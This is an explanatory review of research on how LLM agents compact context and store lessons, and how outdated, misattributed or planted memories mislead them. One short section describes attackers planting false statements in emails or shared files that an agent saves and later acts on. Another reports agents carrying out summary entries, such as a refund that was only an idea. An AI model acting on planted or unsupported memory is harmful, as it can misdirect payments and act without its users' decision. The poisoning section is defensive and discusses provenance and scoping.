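Mishra and Mishra's agents rewrote their summaries only a few times, but an agent in regular use may compact its context several times during one long task and revise its stored lessons after every task for months. Losses and mistakes can build up over these rewrites. After OpenAI's Codex compacts a conversation, it displays a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate" (quoted in *Context Compaction Theory*, 2026).

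### Making room during a task

Compaction by summary replaces the conversation with a summary written by a model. Clearing replaces only old tool results, such as the contents of a file, with a short placeholder. It keeps the agent's reasoning and the record of each tool call. If the agent needs the file later, it can reopen it. An agent can also save notes to files outside the context, where they remain available in later sessions.

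Isabella He (2026), in *Context engineering*, a guide for Anthropic's customers, tried all three methods on an agent that was reviewing research on ageing. The agent read eight documents of about 41,000 tokens each, four at a time. Without any of the methods, its context grew to 335,000 tokens, 96% of which was the text of the documents. Clearing kept it to 173,000 tokens. With compaction, the agent's context peaked at 169,000 tokens, and a summary of 2,800 tokens then replaced the conversation. (The peak leaves out the call that wrote the summary, which had to read all eight documents.)

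The summary contained all three main facts the test looked for and none of the three obscure figures from the documents' appendices. The check was crude because it only searched the summary for strings such as "18". The run also shows a risk of compacting at a fixed size. When the context was compacted, the agent had opened the second four documents but had not yet made notes on them. It finished the review without reopening them, so what it wrote about them must have come from the summary or from the model's training.

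When an agent started a second session with 3,000 tokens of notes from the first, it opened four documents instead of eight. But taking notes did not shrink the context of the first session, which still reached 172,000 tokens. The comparison measured context size and the number of documents opened, not the quality of the reviews.

Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) reported that clearing old tool results improved performance by 29% on an internal test of multi-step searching, and that clearing combined with a memory tool improved it by 39%. Adding the memory tool raised performance about 8% above clearing alone. Anthropic did not publish the starting score or the number of tasks. If the agent первоначально completed half of its tasks, it would complete about 65% with clearing and 70% with both, but if it started at a fifth, it would reach only about 26%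 and 28%. In a separate test with 100 turns of web searching, clearing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks that they would otherwise have failed by running out of context.

### Summaries against hidden tool output

*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared summarising with clearing on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. One version of the coding agent hid all tool output older than the last ten turns. Another summarised 21 turns at a time and also kept the last ten in full. The table shows the share of problems solved and the average cost per problem.

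| Model | Everything kept | Old output hidden | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

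Both methods usually halved the cost, and the simpler one solved about as many problems as summarising. Most differences in success rate are within the margin of error of about 4 percentage points. But Gemini with reasoning (last row) solved significantly fewer problems with either method, and its success rate fell 9 points with summaries. Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that managing the context saves money without significantly harming performance, but that holds for only four of their five set-ups.

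Summaries cut costs less than expected, partly because they made some runs longer. Gemini without reasoning took an average of 52 turns with summaries and 44 with hidden output. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries obscure the signs of failure that would otherwise lead an agent to stop. Writing the summaries also accounted for up to 7% of the total cost.

Hiding old output slows the growth of the context but doesn't stop it, so a very long task may still need a summary. A hybrid that hid old output from the start and summarised only after many more turns cost 7% less than hiding alone and 11% less than summaries alone, though the researchers tested it on only 50 problems. The settings also need adjusting for each agent. In OpenHands, another coding agent, keeping ten turns of output worked badly but keeping 58 worked well. OpenHands leaves failed attempts in its history, so ten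 of its turns may contain much less useful information.

These results probably apply best to coding, where tool output fills about 84% of a typical turn and the agent can usually fetch it again. A shop's agent mostly reads customers' messages, which it can't reread unless they were stored. *Slipstream* (2026) argues more generally against removing text by age or type, because a detail that seems incidental may matter later in a long task.

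### What summaries lose and add

*CliffCompaction* (2026) points out that each new round of summarising can omit or distort more details. Colaco and Lahjouji measured this loss in a small experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model read a long document in pieces, periodically compacting its memory, and then answered questions about 12 facts from the text. When each summary overwrote the previous memory, the model recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts, and did worst when it compacted most often. When it could search an archive of the original pieces, it recalled about 95%. Recall was poor even with infrequent summaries, so the experiment gives little support to Colaco and Lahjouji's prediction that errors accelerate as summaries accumulate. It does support keeping the originals, although searching for 12 clearly labelled facts is easier than searching a real history.

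Summaries also tend to lose the connections between a tool's output, the decision it led to and the action that followed, according to *Beyond Compaction* (2026). An agent may then have a record of the fix it chose but not the reason, so it can't easily check whether the reason still holds.

A summary can also add things that the agent never learned from its tools. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined a widely used compaction method and found that 67.7% of the pending work in its summaries had no source in the tools' output. The researchers traced 29 of 35 failed runs to an action that carried out a particular entry in the summary. Most of the 29 compaction prompts they read from popular agents call for decisions and next steps, which encourages such entries. Suppose the shop's agent considers offering a customer a refund, and the summary lists "refund the customer" as the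 next step. After compaction, the agent can no longer see that the refund was only an idea.

Those figures don't show that two-thirds of the entries were wrong. Plans normally come from the model rather than its tools, and successful runs may follow summaries just as closely. But an unsupported plan is hard to verify once the conversation that produced it is gone. The paper's remedy is to have a model compare each entry with the tool output, so that software can prune entries that contain only plans or interpretations.

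The timing of compaction also matters. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) criticises both of the usual rules for when to compact. An agent that waits until its context is nearly full may work for many steps with outdated and mistaken text, while one that compacts on a schedule may do so partway through a piece of work and lose information it needs to finish it. Coding agents can also lose their newest findings, because many summaries compress recent text as heavily as old text. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) notes that the agents then use time and tokens to rediscover them. Keeping the last few turns in full, as Lindenbauer and colleagues did, should prevent much of this loss.

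### Context collapse and small edits

Some agents carry a set of written advice from one task to the next. In Dynamic Cheatsheet, for example, a model rewrites the whole set after each task. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report a failure of this approach on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps such as email. After 60 steps, the advice was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the advice in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no advice. Zhang and colleagues call this "context collapse". It is a single case, but it shows that one rewrite can erase advice built up over dozens of earlier ones.

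ACE, the proposed alternative to rewriting the whole text, stores advice as a list of short items, each with an identifier and counts of how often it has helped or misled the agent. After a task, one call to the model draws lessons from what happened, and another turns them into a few new items. Ordinary software then adds these to the list, updates the counts and merges items whose embeddings are nearly the same. Because the model never rewrites the whole list, no single update can erase most of it.

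Zhang and colleagues tested ACE's small edits by having a model rewrite all the advice instead. On AppWorld's standard tasks, the agent averaged 53.3% without advice, 56.9% with full rewrites, and 70.3% with small edits. The small edits therefore account for about 13 of the 17 percentage points that ACE gained.

ACE depends on reliable feedback. In AppWorld, an agent can often tell whether its code ran. But when Zhang and colleagues had an agent label figures in financial documents without giving it the correct answers, learning as it went lowered its accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%. Occasional bad advice did less harm. When the researchers gave the agent the correct answers but added harmful advice at every fifth step, its accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 78.3% without the harmful advice. Accuracy fell below the agent's original score only when they added harmful advice at every step.

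A long list of advice also roughly doubled the input tokens per task on AppWorld, from 172,000 to 366,000, although in a test with GPT-5.1 the provider's cache supplied 92% of the agent's input.

### Lessons that get worse with experience

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* tracked the effects of hundreds of memory updates. The researchers gave the models successful attempts or correct solutions to learn from, so that bad experience could not explain any decline. They compared consolidating all of this material in one pass with updating the stored lessons after each problem or small batch (streaming).

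Their best-known result comes from ARC-AGI, a collection of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of these puzzles without memory. It then wrote lessons from the correct solutions to the same 19 puzzles and tried them again. With lessons written in one pass, it solved 18. With lessons it had updated puzzle by puzzle for ten rounds, it solved 10, or about 53%. (The text of the paper gives 54%. The abstract mistakenly presents that figure as the share of puzzles the model failed.)

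Over ten repetitions, the average was 70.0% with one-pass lessons and 55.8% with streamed lessons. Either even a single consolidation did some damage, or the original 100% was partly luck, since the researchers chose puzzles the model had just solved and a model doesn't always solve the same puzzle twice. Their larger test, on 33 puzzles, is more informative. GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of streamed updates and 38.5% after ten. The choice of puzzles can't explain the fall between the first round and the tenth, because the model was using memory in both.

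In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent running GPT-5.4-mini completed 20% of 50 shopping tasks without memory. It completed 64% with routines that a system called Agent Workflow Memory had distilled from 8 examples, but only 20% with routines distilled from 128. Records of the examples themselves remained useful as their number grew. One bad routine led the agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of "Buy Now", and the success rate rose when the researchers deleted it.

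The performance of stronger models also declined. The researchers gave four of them a general-purpose coding agent, the largest reasoning budget available and full freedom to inspect, revise and delete their own notes. The table shows the share of 50 ARC-AGI puzzles they solved.

| Model | Without memory | At its best | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
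| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The middle column makes the decline look slightly larger than it is, because the best of several scores is partly luck, but all four models ended at least five puzzles below their best. Claude Sonnet 5 kept almost half of its gain. GPT-5.5 ended five puzzles below its score without memory, though that difference could be due to chance.

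The researchers also tested seven published memory systems, and each declined in at least one setting. Despite its small edits, ACE ended 50 points below its peak on AppWorld with GPT-5.4-mini and 10 points below with Claude Sonnet 5. Zhang and colleagues had reported large gains for ACE on the same benchmark with other models, so small edits seem to help but don't guarantee that the advice will stay useful.

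A longer context does not explain the decline, since padding the prompt with unsolved puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, lowered accuracy by less than 4 points. An automatic search for a better prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy with damaged lessons from 47.9% to 66.3%, but the instructions in that prompt were to treat the lessons as tentative hints and ignore them if they conflicted with the model's own reasoning.

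### How the lessons go wrong

Some lessons combine experiences that don't belong together. The ARC-AGI stream contained six types of puzzle. When the model could keep examples without summarising them, it collected all six types, but only after 71 steps and 568 examples. When it had to write lessons from each batch of eight new examples, it often merged different types. Separating the tasks by type before consolidation produced better lessons, and lessons deteriorated faster when batches were mixed. A shop's agent could make the same mistake by combining a complaint about stale coffee with one about a late parcel and concluding that every complaint calls for a replacement.

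Other lessons lose the conditions under which they apply. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, some tasks require the agent to put an object somewhere, and others require cleaning it first. Lessons from one kind of task became general enough to mislead the agent on the other. The researchers also ran a sequence of 15 science tasks in which one agent kept consolidating everything it had learned while another wrote fresh lessons for each task. A language model judged that the first agent accumulated over-general lessons at about five times the rate of the second, and useless ones at about 20 times the rate. This is the loss of precision that Liang and colleagues define, built up over many updates.

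Narrow experience causes the opposite problem. When the researchers repeatedly gave the model puzzles that needed the same strategy, it still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. Its lessons described the examples instead of the strategy. If a shop's agent learns about deliveries only from orders for coffee filters, it may write a procedure that fails for anything too large for a letterbox.

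The researchers then restricted what each update could do, to find which part of it caused the damage. These are GPT-5.4's scores on ARC-AGI after 400 updates of one example each.

| What each update could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add, edit and delete lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons only | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons without seeing the existing ones | 70.0% |
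| Keep the original solutions, with no lessons | 76.6% |

The paper identifies editing in place as the most damaging step. Removing the ability to edit lessons, but not to delete them, raised accuracy by about 21 points. But hiding the existing lessons from a model that could only add new ones raised it by 20, so the table doesn't establish whether editing lessons or seeing them did more harm. With batches of eight examples, hiding the existing lessons no longer helped consistently. Hiding them is also impractical because the model can't avoid duplicating lessons it can't see, and in one test the store grew to almost five times as many entries. Deletion was safe and even useful, which suggests that agents can prune a store without rewriting it.

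### Why updated facts survive rewriting better

In Mishra and Mishra's MERIT experiments, by contrast, rewritten summaries were among the best ways to handle facts that had changed. The results differ because updating a changed fact doesn't require an accurate old entry. When a customer moves from Mill Lane to Harbour Street, her latest message gives her current address, so the system can replace the old entry even if it was misspelt or vague. A new value can therefore correct earlier mistakes, as it did in Guo and Guo's simulation of changing permissions.

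A new experience rarely replaces a general lesson in this way. If one customer wants parcels left with the neighbour while she is away and another never wants that, a good lesson has to include both requests and the circumstances that distinguish them. If an earlier rewrite dropped "while she is away", the second request can't restore it, and the model has to build its next lesson on the faulty one.

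The number of rewrites also matters. A condition with a 99% chance of surviving each rewrite has a 95% chance of surviving five rewrites, about the number in MERIT, but less than a 2% chance of surviving 400. Over a longer run, a summary could also lose facts that nobody has mentioned recently, as the ledgers kept by models in Guo and Guo's tests did. Overwriting therefore seems sensible for fields such as an address but not for general lessons.

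### Keeping the original records

The simplest response to these failures is to keep the original records of past attempts and show them to the model. In four repetitions on ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini completed 52% of tasks without memory, 91% with these records, 75% with ACE's lessons, 69% with Agent Workflow Memory and 57% with Dynamic Cheatsheet. Results on AppWorld were more mixed. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best with ACE, at 74%, compared with 70% for the best set of records. Lessons can therefore help, but developers should show that a system for distilling them outperforms the original records before offering it.

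When the researchers let models choose whether to keep, delete or consolidate examples, the models mostly kept them. Nearly all the resulting gain came from the original examples, and the consolidated lessons alone did no better than no memory. Turning consolidation off worked about as well as leaving the choice to the models.

An agent that works for years can't rely on its original records alone. The records keep accumulating, and the retrieval tests showed how much harder it is to find useful ones in a large store. The researchers also accept that reusing experience widely will eventually require some form of abstraction.

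### Consolidating less often

An agent can instead consolidate less often, once it has enough similar cases to compare. In ten repetitions of the ARC-AGI stream, forced memory updates with one example at a time led to 43.2% accuracy after 400 steps, while batches of 32 led to 59.0%. Larger batches made it easier to see which puzzles belonged together and reduced the number of updates, but accuracy stayed well below the 76.6% achieved with the original solutions.

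Letting the model decide when to consolidate was not reliably better than forcing it to. In the same repetitions, accuracy with free choice was 6 points higher for single examples, but 8 points lower for batches of eight and 4 points lower for batches of 32. Part of the problem is evidently the models' judgement about what deserves a general lesson. Developers may do better to set the rule themselves, for example by requiring several cases of the same type before consolidating, or by testing each new lesson as Tang and colleagues do.

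### Training a model to manage its memory

Developers can also try to improve that judgement through training, as *AutoCompact* (2026) does for compaction within a coding task. It gives the agent a command that replaces the earlier conversation with a summary of the current state of the work but leaves the original task unchanged. The agent can use the command whenever it judges that a stage of the work is complete.

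The training has two stages. First, the model learns from its own attempts after a judge has corrected when it compacted, what the summary contained and what it did next. It is then trained with reinforcement learning, where the reward depends only on whether it completes the task. This trains coding and compaction together, since the agent is likely to fail the task if a summary omits something important. When the researchers ignored the trained model's requests to compact, its success rate fell, so the compaction itself contributed to its performance. That comparison doesn't show how much better the learned timing is than a sensible fixed rule.

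Training for memory across tasks is harder because a detail from today's work may matter only months later, and a reward for finishing the present task does not train a model to keep it. Colaco and Lahjouji list stable training of this kind as an open problem and warn that the reward could lead a model to forget too much. Training can also produce a model that keeps too much, as Mem-T did in the MEMAUDIT tests. To address the failures in the ARC-AGI stream, training would have to reward a model for how well its lessons work after hundreds more updates, including on tasks where they should not apply.

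## Tests with outdated, false or misapplied memories

A stored item, such as the customer's old address, can remain intact through hundreds of updates and still mislead an agent. Several research groups have built tests in which the store contains information that the agent should no longer use, or should not use for the current request.

### Changes that nobody announces

In most tests of updated facts, somebody states the new fact outright. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests changes that a reader has to infer. Some are same-subject changes, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up the utilities for a new apartment in Portland but never mentions leaving Seattle. Others are knock-on changes, where news about one thing undermines a belief about another. For example, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions breaking a leg playing basketball. The message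 doesn't mention cycling, but it makes a new bike route poor advice for a while.

The benchmark has 400 scenarios with three questions each. For the cyclist, the direct question is whether the user still cycles to work. The false-premise question assumes the user does and asks for a bike maintenance plan. The ordinary request asks for a commuting plan for the week and mentions neither the bike nor the leg. The two relevant conversations appear among unrelated ones in a history of up to 150,000 tokens.

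The table shows the percentage of answers that took the change into account, first for same-subject changes and then for knock-on changes. The last three rows are memory systems, all running GPT-4o mini. CUPMEM is Chao and colleagues' own design.

| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
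| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| Mem0 | 17 / 3.5 | 1 / 0 | 22 / 6.5 | 8.3 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMEM | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the models without a memory system. It recognised 92% of same-subject changes when asked directly, but when the question assumed the old fact, it corrected the assumption only 30% of the time. People often build such assumptions into their requests. For example, "Can you send the filters to Mill Lane as usual?" assumes that the delivery address hasn't changed.

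The newest models in the test came out in February and March 2026, and later ones may do better. All 1,200 questions concern a belief that has stopped being true, so the benchmark doesn't penalise a system that discards old beliefs too readily. Some of the inferences are also weak. In one published example, a user who has settled into life in Portland later complains of relentless dry heat and a bark scorpion in a boot. Chao and colleagues count this as evidence that the user has left Portland, but a holiday in Arizona would explain it just as well, so a careful agent would ask whether the user had moved.

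The researchers measured attention inside two Qwen models and found little from the newer conversation to the older one, which suggests that the models did not update the old information while processing the newer conversation. The question drew attention to both conversations, and on the ordinary requests, correct answers tended to coincide with relatively more attention to the newer one. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the scores, since a question that assumes the old fact gives the model another cue to attend to the older conversation.

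### Retrieving the change without acting on it

LightMem, the best of the five published memory systems in the test, often gave wrong answers even when its search returned the right information. The search returned the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions, yet 56.1% of the answers to those questions were wrong. It ranked the old evidence first 88% of the time and the new evidence first 5% of the time. For false-premise questions, 99% of the answers were wrong even when the search had returned the new evidence.

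LightMem could have fixed the problem earlier, when the new message arrived. It looked up the three most similar entries in the store, and these included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases, but it updated only 3.3% of those entries. The old and new facts then stayed in the store together, much as they appeared together in the search results that misled the agents tested by Mishra and Mishra.

CUPMEM tries to settle the matter when the message arrives. It first extracts any change in the user's circumstances. It then collects the old items that the change might affect, including items on related subjects, since a move can affect a commute and an injury can affect a sport. For each of these, a language model chooses one of four verdicts:

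- keep the item, because it still holds
- mark it stale, so that it remains only as history
- replace it with the new value
- mark the current value as unknown

The last verdict is useful when a message undermines an old fact without supplying a new one. If the customer had written only "we've just moved", the shop could no longer rely on the Mill Lane address but would have no replacement. An ordinary fact store would keep Mill Lane because nothing had overwritten it. CUPMEM would mark her address as unknown. It might also reconsider the note about leaving parcels with the neighbour, since the neighbour presumably still lives on Mill Lane. When answering a question, the system treats only active items as current and blocks any assumption in the request that the store has marked stale or unknown.

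This raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with most of the gain coming from direct and false-premise questions. On ordinary requests, CUPMEM scored 32% and 43%, compared with 71% and 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro reading the history without a memory system. Those requests are closest to an agent's everyday work, and they require the model to recall the changed fact unprompted and use it in a plan. A stronger model might make better use of the same store.

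### When an old memory is worse than none

In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent keeps relying on experience after the world has changed. They used simple programs instead of a language model, so that only the memory varied. In each run, a program chose a tool for each of 160 tasks. A hidden rule determined which tool worked, and it reversed in the third quarter of the run.

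During the reversal, an agent without memory succeeded 30.9% of the time. An agent that stored all its experience succeeded 21.0% of the time, because it kept choosing the tool that used to work. A third agent, which replaced old records with new ones, also succeeded 21.0% of the time. It saved only its successes, so as long as it repeated the old choice, it had no new success to save. Overwriting works when someone states the new fact, but here the agent had to learn from its failures.

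Zhou and colleagues' system, TEPA, counts failures as evidence. Each record has a key that identifies its subject, a claim, a number s of observations that supported the claim and a number f that contradicted it. The estimated chance that the claim still holds is

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

TEPA retires a record when q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. Under that criterion alone, a record with 10 confirmations would need 25 contradictions before the system dropped it. To react faster, TEPA also retires a record when it has at least three recent outcomes and fewer than 34% of them were successes. Searches skip retired records, but the system keeps them in an archive and can restore them if the old rule returns.

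With TEPA, the success rate during the reversal was 95.0%, and most errors came in the first few tasks, before enough failures had accumulated. With retirement switched off, the success rate was 21.1%. The results were nearly the same when the programs worked on real files.

Zhou and colleagues also give a condition for when memory does more harm than good. If the agent sees an outdated item in a share ξ of tasks and follows it in a share η of those, and b is the benefit from items that are still correct, the condition is ξη > b. For example, an agent that sees an outdated address in 80% of tasks and uses it in half of those loses 40 percentage points, so memory helps overall only if the correct items add more than that.

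Retiring outdated records removes this harm but doesn't guarantee a benefit. In a test where users' preferences reversed, keeping every record led to 13.8% success after the reversal, compared with 83.7% for no memory and 87.2% for a version of TEPA that tries out each new record before using it. Over the whole run, that version did no better than having no memory. When a language model answered questions about facts that had been stated and then replaced, TEPA scored 89.0%, the same as simple overwriting and well above the 58.3% from keeping everything. On questions that required combining several facts, TEPA scored only 4%, compared with 8% for keeping everything.

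TEPA depends on accurate keys, because it can retire a record only if the keys show that the new evidence concerns the same thing. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026) tested what happens when the keys are wrong in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*. With correct keys, none of the 1,200 prompts contained an outdated value, compared with 70.3% when the store ignored the keys. When they made the store miss a fifth of the matches, 37% of prompts contained an outdated value. When they made it merge unrelated facts at the same rate, the current value was missing for 22.5% of requests.

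Those tests used a known list of subjects, such as the time of a regular meeting. LongMemEval's ordinary conversations had no such list, and none of the key-assigning methods tested there linked more than 6.2% of revisions to the facts they revised. At that rate, an outdated fact would almost never be retired, however good the rule for retiring it. Better matching would still miss indirect changes, such as a broken leg that stops someone cycling to work, because the injury and the commute are different subjects.

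### Facts that rest on other facts

A knock-on change is easier to handle if the store records which items depend on which. Tether did this for software libraries, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, do it for general memories. In their example, an agent records that a hotel has rooms, concludes that the hotel suits the trip, and decides to book it. The agent then learns that the hotel is sold out on 10 January.

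PACMI marks the record about rooms as superseded. It follows a "supports" link to the conclusion, which now needs verification, and a "used by" link to the decision, which it keeps only as history. Records with no link to the superseded one stay active, even if they are worded almost identically. Retiring every record that resembled the outdated one would remove some good records.

On 300 questions about 100 such cases, with DeepSeek V4 Pro writing the answers, PACMI got 99% right and the best alternative, based on A-MEM, got 90%. Following the links was not the main reason for PACMI's lead, since turning that step off raised the number of errors only from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance. PACMI also compares each question's assumptions with the superseded records. Without that step, errors on the 100 false-premise questions rose from 3 to 50.

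These results, from a different model, support STALE's finding about false premises. A plain search that favoured recent items got every question about the current state right, but only 39% of those that assumed an outdated state. PACMI's check on assumptions required one extra model call per question in this test.

The test was too small to show how much dependency links can help. Each case had six earlier memories and one new one, and the model read five of the seven, so it usually saw the new evidence regardless of the links. Annotators also supplied the links between the earlier memories, whereas Tether had to find its own.

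One alternative system in the test used a language model to rewrite old memories to match the new evidence. It answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, while every other system scored at least 95%.

### True memories in the wrong place

An item can also be true and up to date but belong to another occasion or another person. *RaMem* (Yang, Kan et al., 2026) uses the term "context collapse" for the confusion of occasions. A memory system that shortens conversations into separate facts often drops the details that link each fact to its occasion. If the customer planned two trips last year, a search for "what did she decide about delivery while she was away?" may return her decision from the wrong trip. In the examples analysed, the existing system SimpleMem ranked an item from the wrong occasion first in 44% to 54% of cases, depending on the model.

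RaMem labels each stored item with when the event happened, when the conversation took place and who was involved. It then works out which times and people a question refers to, so "after the appointment in late March" becomes a range of dates. Matching items rank first, and the others stay in the results in case the system has misread the question. The model that writes the answer also receives the labels.

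RaMem's gains over SimpleMem on LoCoMo are smaller than reported. With GPT-4.1 mini, the published averages are 54.2 for RaMem and 43.2 for SimpleMem, but only SimpleMem's is the plain mean of its scores on four types of question. RaMem's plain mean is 47.4, which reduces the gain from 11 points to about 4. With GPT-4o, the gain between plain means is about 7 points.

Shuffling the labels among the items while leaving the text unchanged showed more clearly how much wrong labels harm retrieval. On questions that refer to a particular time, the share of searches with the right item in the top ten fell from 81% to 24%. This is a reason to have software record dates and participants at the time of the conversation instead of asking a model to guess them later.

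Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context*, distinguish an item's relevance from its admissibility, meaning whether the agent may use it for the current request. In one example, the agent is asked which seasonal ingredients Monica chose at the market. The search finds a note about smoked trout and greens at a market, but the note belongs to a Dr Ellison. In another, a user's question about a phone matches details about its battery that the user had asked the agent to forget. Admissibility also depends on the question. An old medication schedule is the wrong answer to "When do I take it?" but is needed to answer "How has the timing changed?"

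The researchers compared searching everyone's records with searching only those of the person concerned. Among searches that found enough of the evidence, the average share of items from the wrong person fell from 8.4% to zero. The share of needed items in the top 20 rose from 43% to 53%, and the accuracy of three models that answered questions from the results rose by 5 to 7 percentage points. Some of this improvement was guaranteed, because the labels identifying whose records were whose were complete and all the needed evidence was in the right person's records. But many products could supply similar labels from the logged-in account.

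GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash could not replace the labels by identifying inadmissible items from their wording alone. When limited to wrongly rejecting at most 1% of the needed evidence, neither model detected a single violation. The wording can omit the information needed to judge an item, such as whose shopping trip a sentence about trout describes.

Deng and Sinchaisri's test included 223 requests in which a first name could refer to more than one person. Even with every outdated value removed, 145 of the resulting prompts contained the requested fact about the wrong person.

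### Memories that somebody planted

Bad records can be accidental, like the outdated ones that lowered the score of MERIT's fact store by 20 percentage points, but someone can also plant them. An agent that reads emails, web pages or shared files may save a false statement from one of them and act on it in a later session, when the original text is no longer in its context and the statement looks like any other memory.

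Recording where each memory came from offers some protection. If the shop's memory store shows that a new refund account came from an unknown sender, software can stop that item from influencing a payment. Limiting a search to one customer's records also keeps out anything an attacker has put in another account. Both defences require the software to record the source itself, since an attacker can lie in the text about who sent it.

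But an authentic source can still be wrong or dishonest, as in Saidi's example of a correctly signed falsehood. An agent also needs to check important items against the current state of the world. This is possible for code, and GitHub has tested it by adding false items to an agent's memory.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an agent is about to act on a stored item that has a probability p of being out of date, and acting on an outdated item would lose L. Without a check, the expected loss is pL. A check costs c and catches a share r of the errors, so the expected loss with a check is c + (1 − r)pL. The check is worthwhile when

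pL > c + (1 − r)pL,

which simplifies to

r · p · L > c.

If a stored item has a 5% chance of being out of date, and a check that catches every error costs one cent, the check is worth making only when a mistake would cost more than 20 cents. The check prevents an average loss of half a cent if a mistake would cost 10 cents, and $2 if it would cost $40.

Asking a customer to confirm her address costs more. If her time and the delay cost $1, the break-even loss is $20, so the shop should ask before sending a $40 order but not before sending a $10 box of filters, even though the address on file is equally reliable in both cases. The right value of p also depends on the messages the agent has received. If one mentions a new kitchen or a change of job, 5% may be far too low.

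The rule assumes a check never raises a false alarm and that catching an error avoids the whole loss. Often neither is true. If a check suggests the address is wrong and the agent can't find the right one, the agent has to hold the parcel, which causes some loss too.

In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study an agent that can act on a memory, check it first or decline to act. They prove that as the possible loss grows, the best choice moves from acting to checking and, if checks are imperfect, eventually to declining without a check. This is because a check is worthwhile only if its result could change what the agent does.

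Suppose again that the address has a 5% chance of being wrong and a check costs one cent. This time the check gives the right verdict 95% of the time, whether the address is good or bad, and declining to send the parcel costs $2. A warning is then as likely to be false as true, since

0.05 × 0.95 = 0.95 × 0.05,

so after a warning the address has a 50% chance of being wrong. After an all-clear, the chance is about 0.28%.

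| Loss if the address is wrong | Best choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below about $4.20 | Send | A warning would not justify the $2 cost of declining, or would save less than the check costs |
| From about $4.20 to $720 | Check | The agent sends after an all-clear and declines after a warning |
| Above about $720 | Decline | The risk that remains after an all-clear is too high for the check to pay |

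Under the simple rule, an agent would check for any loss above about 21 cents, because the rule counts every error the check catches as fully avoided. Both methods give the same advice for losses of 10 cents and $40, but they differ in between, where the agent would send the parcel even after a warning. With a perfect check there is no upper limit, and an agent should check before even the most serious action as long as the check costs less than $1.90.

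The researchers built these ideas into AMV-Guard, a program that reviews each action an agent proposes. It identifies the stored facts that the action relies on, estimates how likely each is to be wrong from signs such as its age and source, and chooses the check with the greatest expected value. It repeats this after each result until no further check is worth running. The table shows results from ToolSandbox, a benchmark in which agents send messages and change phone settings. The static version uses the same estimates but doesn't adapt its checks to earlier results.

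| Policy | Harmful actions let through | Average checking cost | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 66.7% | 0 | 68.2% |
| Check everything | 23.7% | 1.98 | 74.6% |
| Static version | 0% | 1.84 | 72.3% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 73.9% |

Checking everything still let many harmful actions through, because no tool could check some of the facts and some checks gave wrong answers. A safe agent therefore also had to decline some actions. AMV-Guard did this and spent a third less on checks than the static version. When the action and memory stayed the same and only the size of the loss changed, AMV-Guard ran checks in 0% of low-loss cases, 16% of medium-loss cases and 63% of high-loss cases.

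The zero in the table covers only mistakes about stored facts. When the researchers included the agent's own planning errors, 7% of runs ended in harm. Results were also weaker on AppWorld, where they transferred only the decision rule. Compared with always acting, the rule reduced harmful actions from 19% to 8%, but it also reduced completed tasks from 35.5% to 28%. Someone also has to specify how bad each kind of mistake would be. A shop can estimate the cost of a lost parcel more easily than the harm of sending a customer's new address to her former partner.

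### Checking a source or asking the user

The right way to check a remembered detail depends on who or what can settle the question. An agent can look up opening hours on a restaurant's website, but only the user can tell it what "make it like last time" means. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, 2026) tested whether models recognise this difference by giving each one something from an earlier conversation and a new request, then asking it to choose one of four actions.

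| Earlier information | New request | Right choice |
|---|---|---|
| "I always prefer dark mode" | Set up a new workspace | Save it as a lasting preference |
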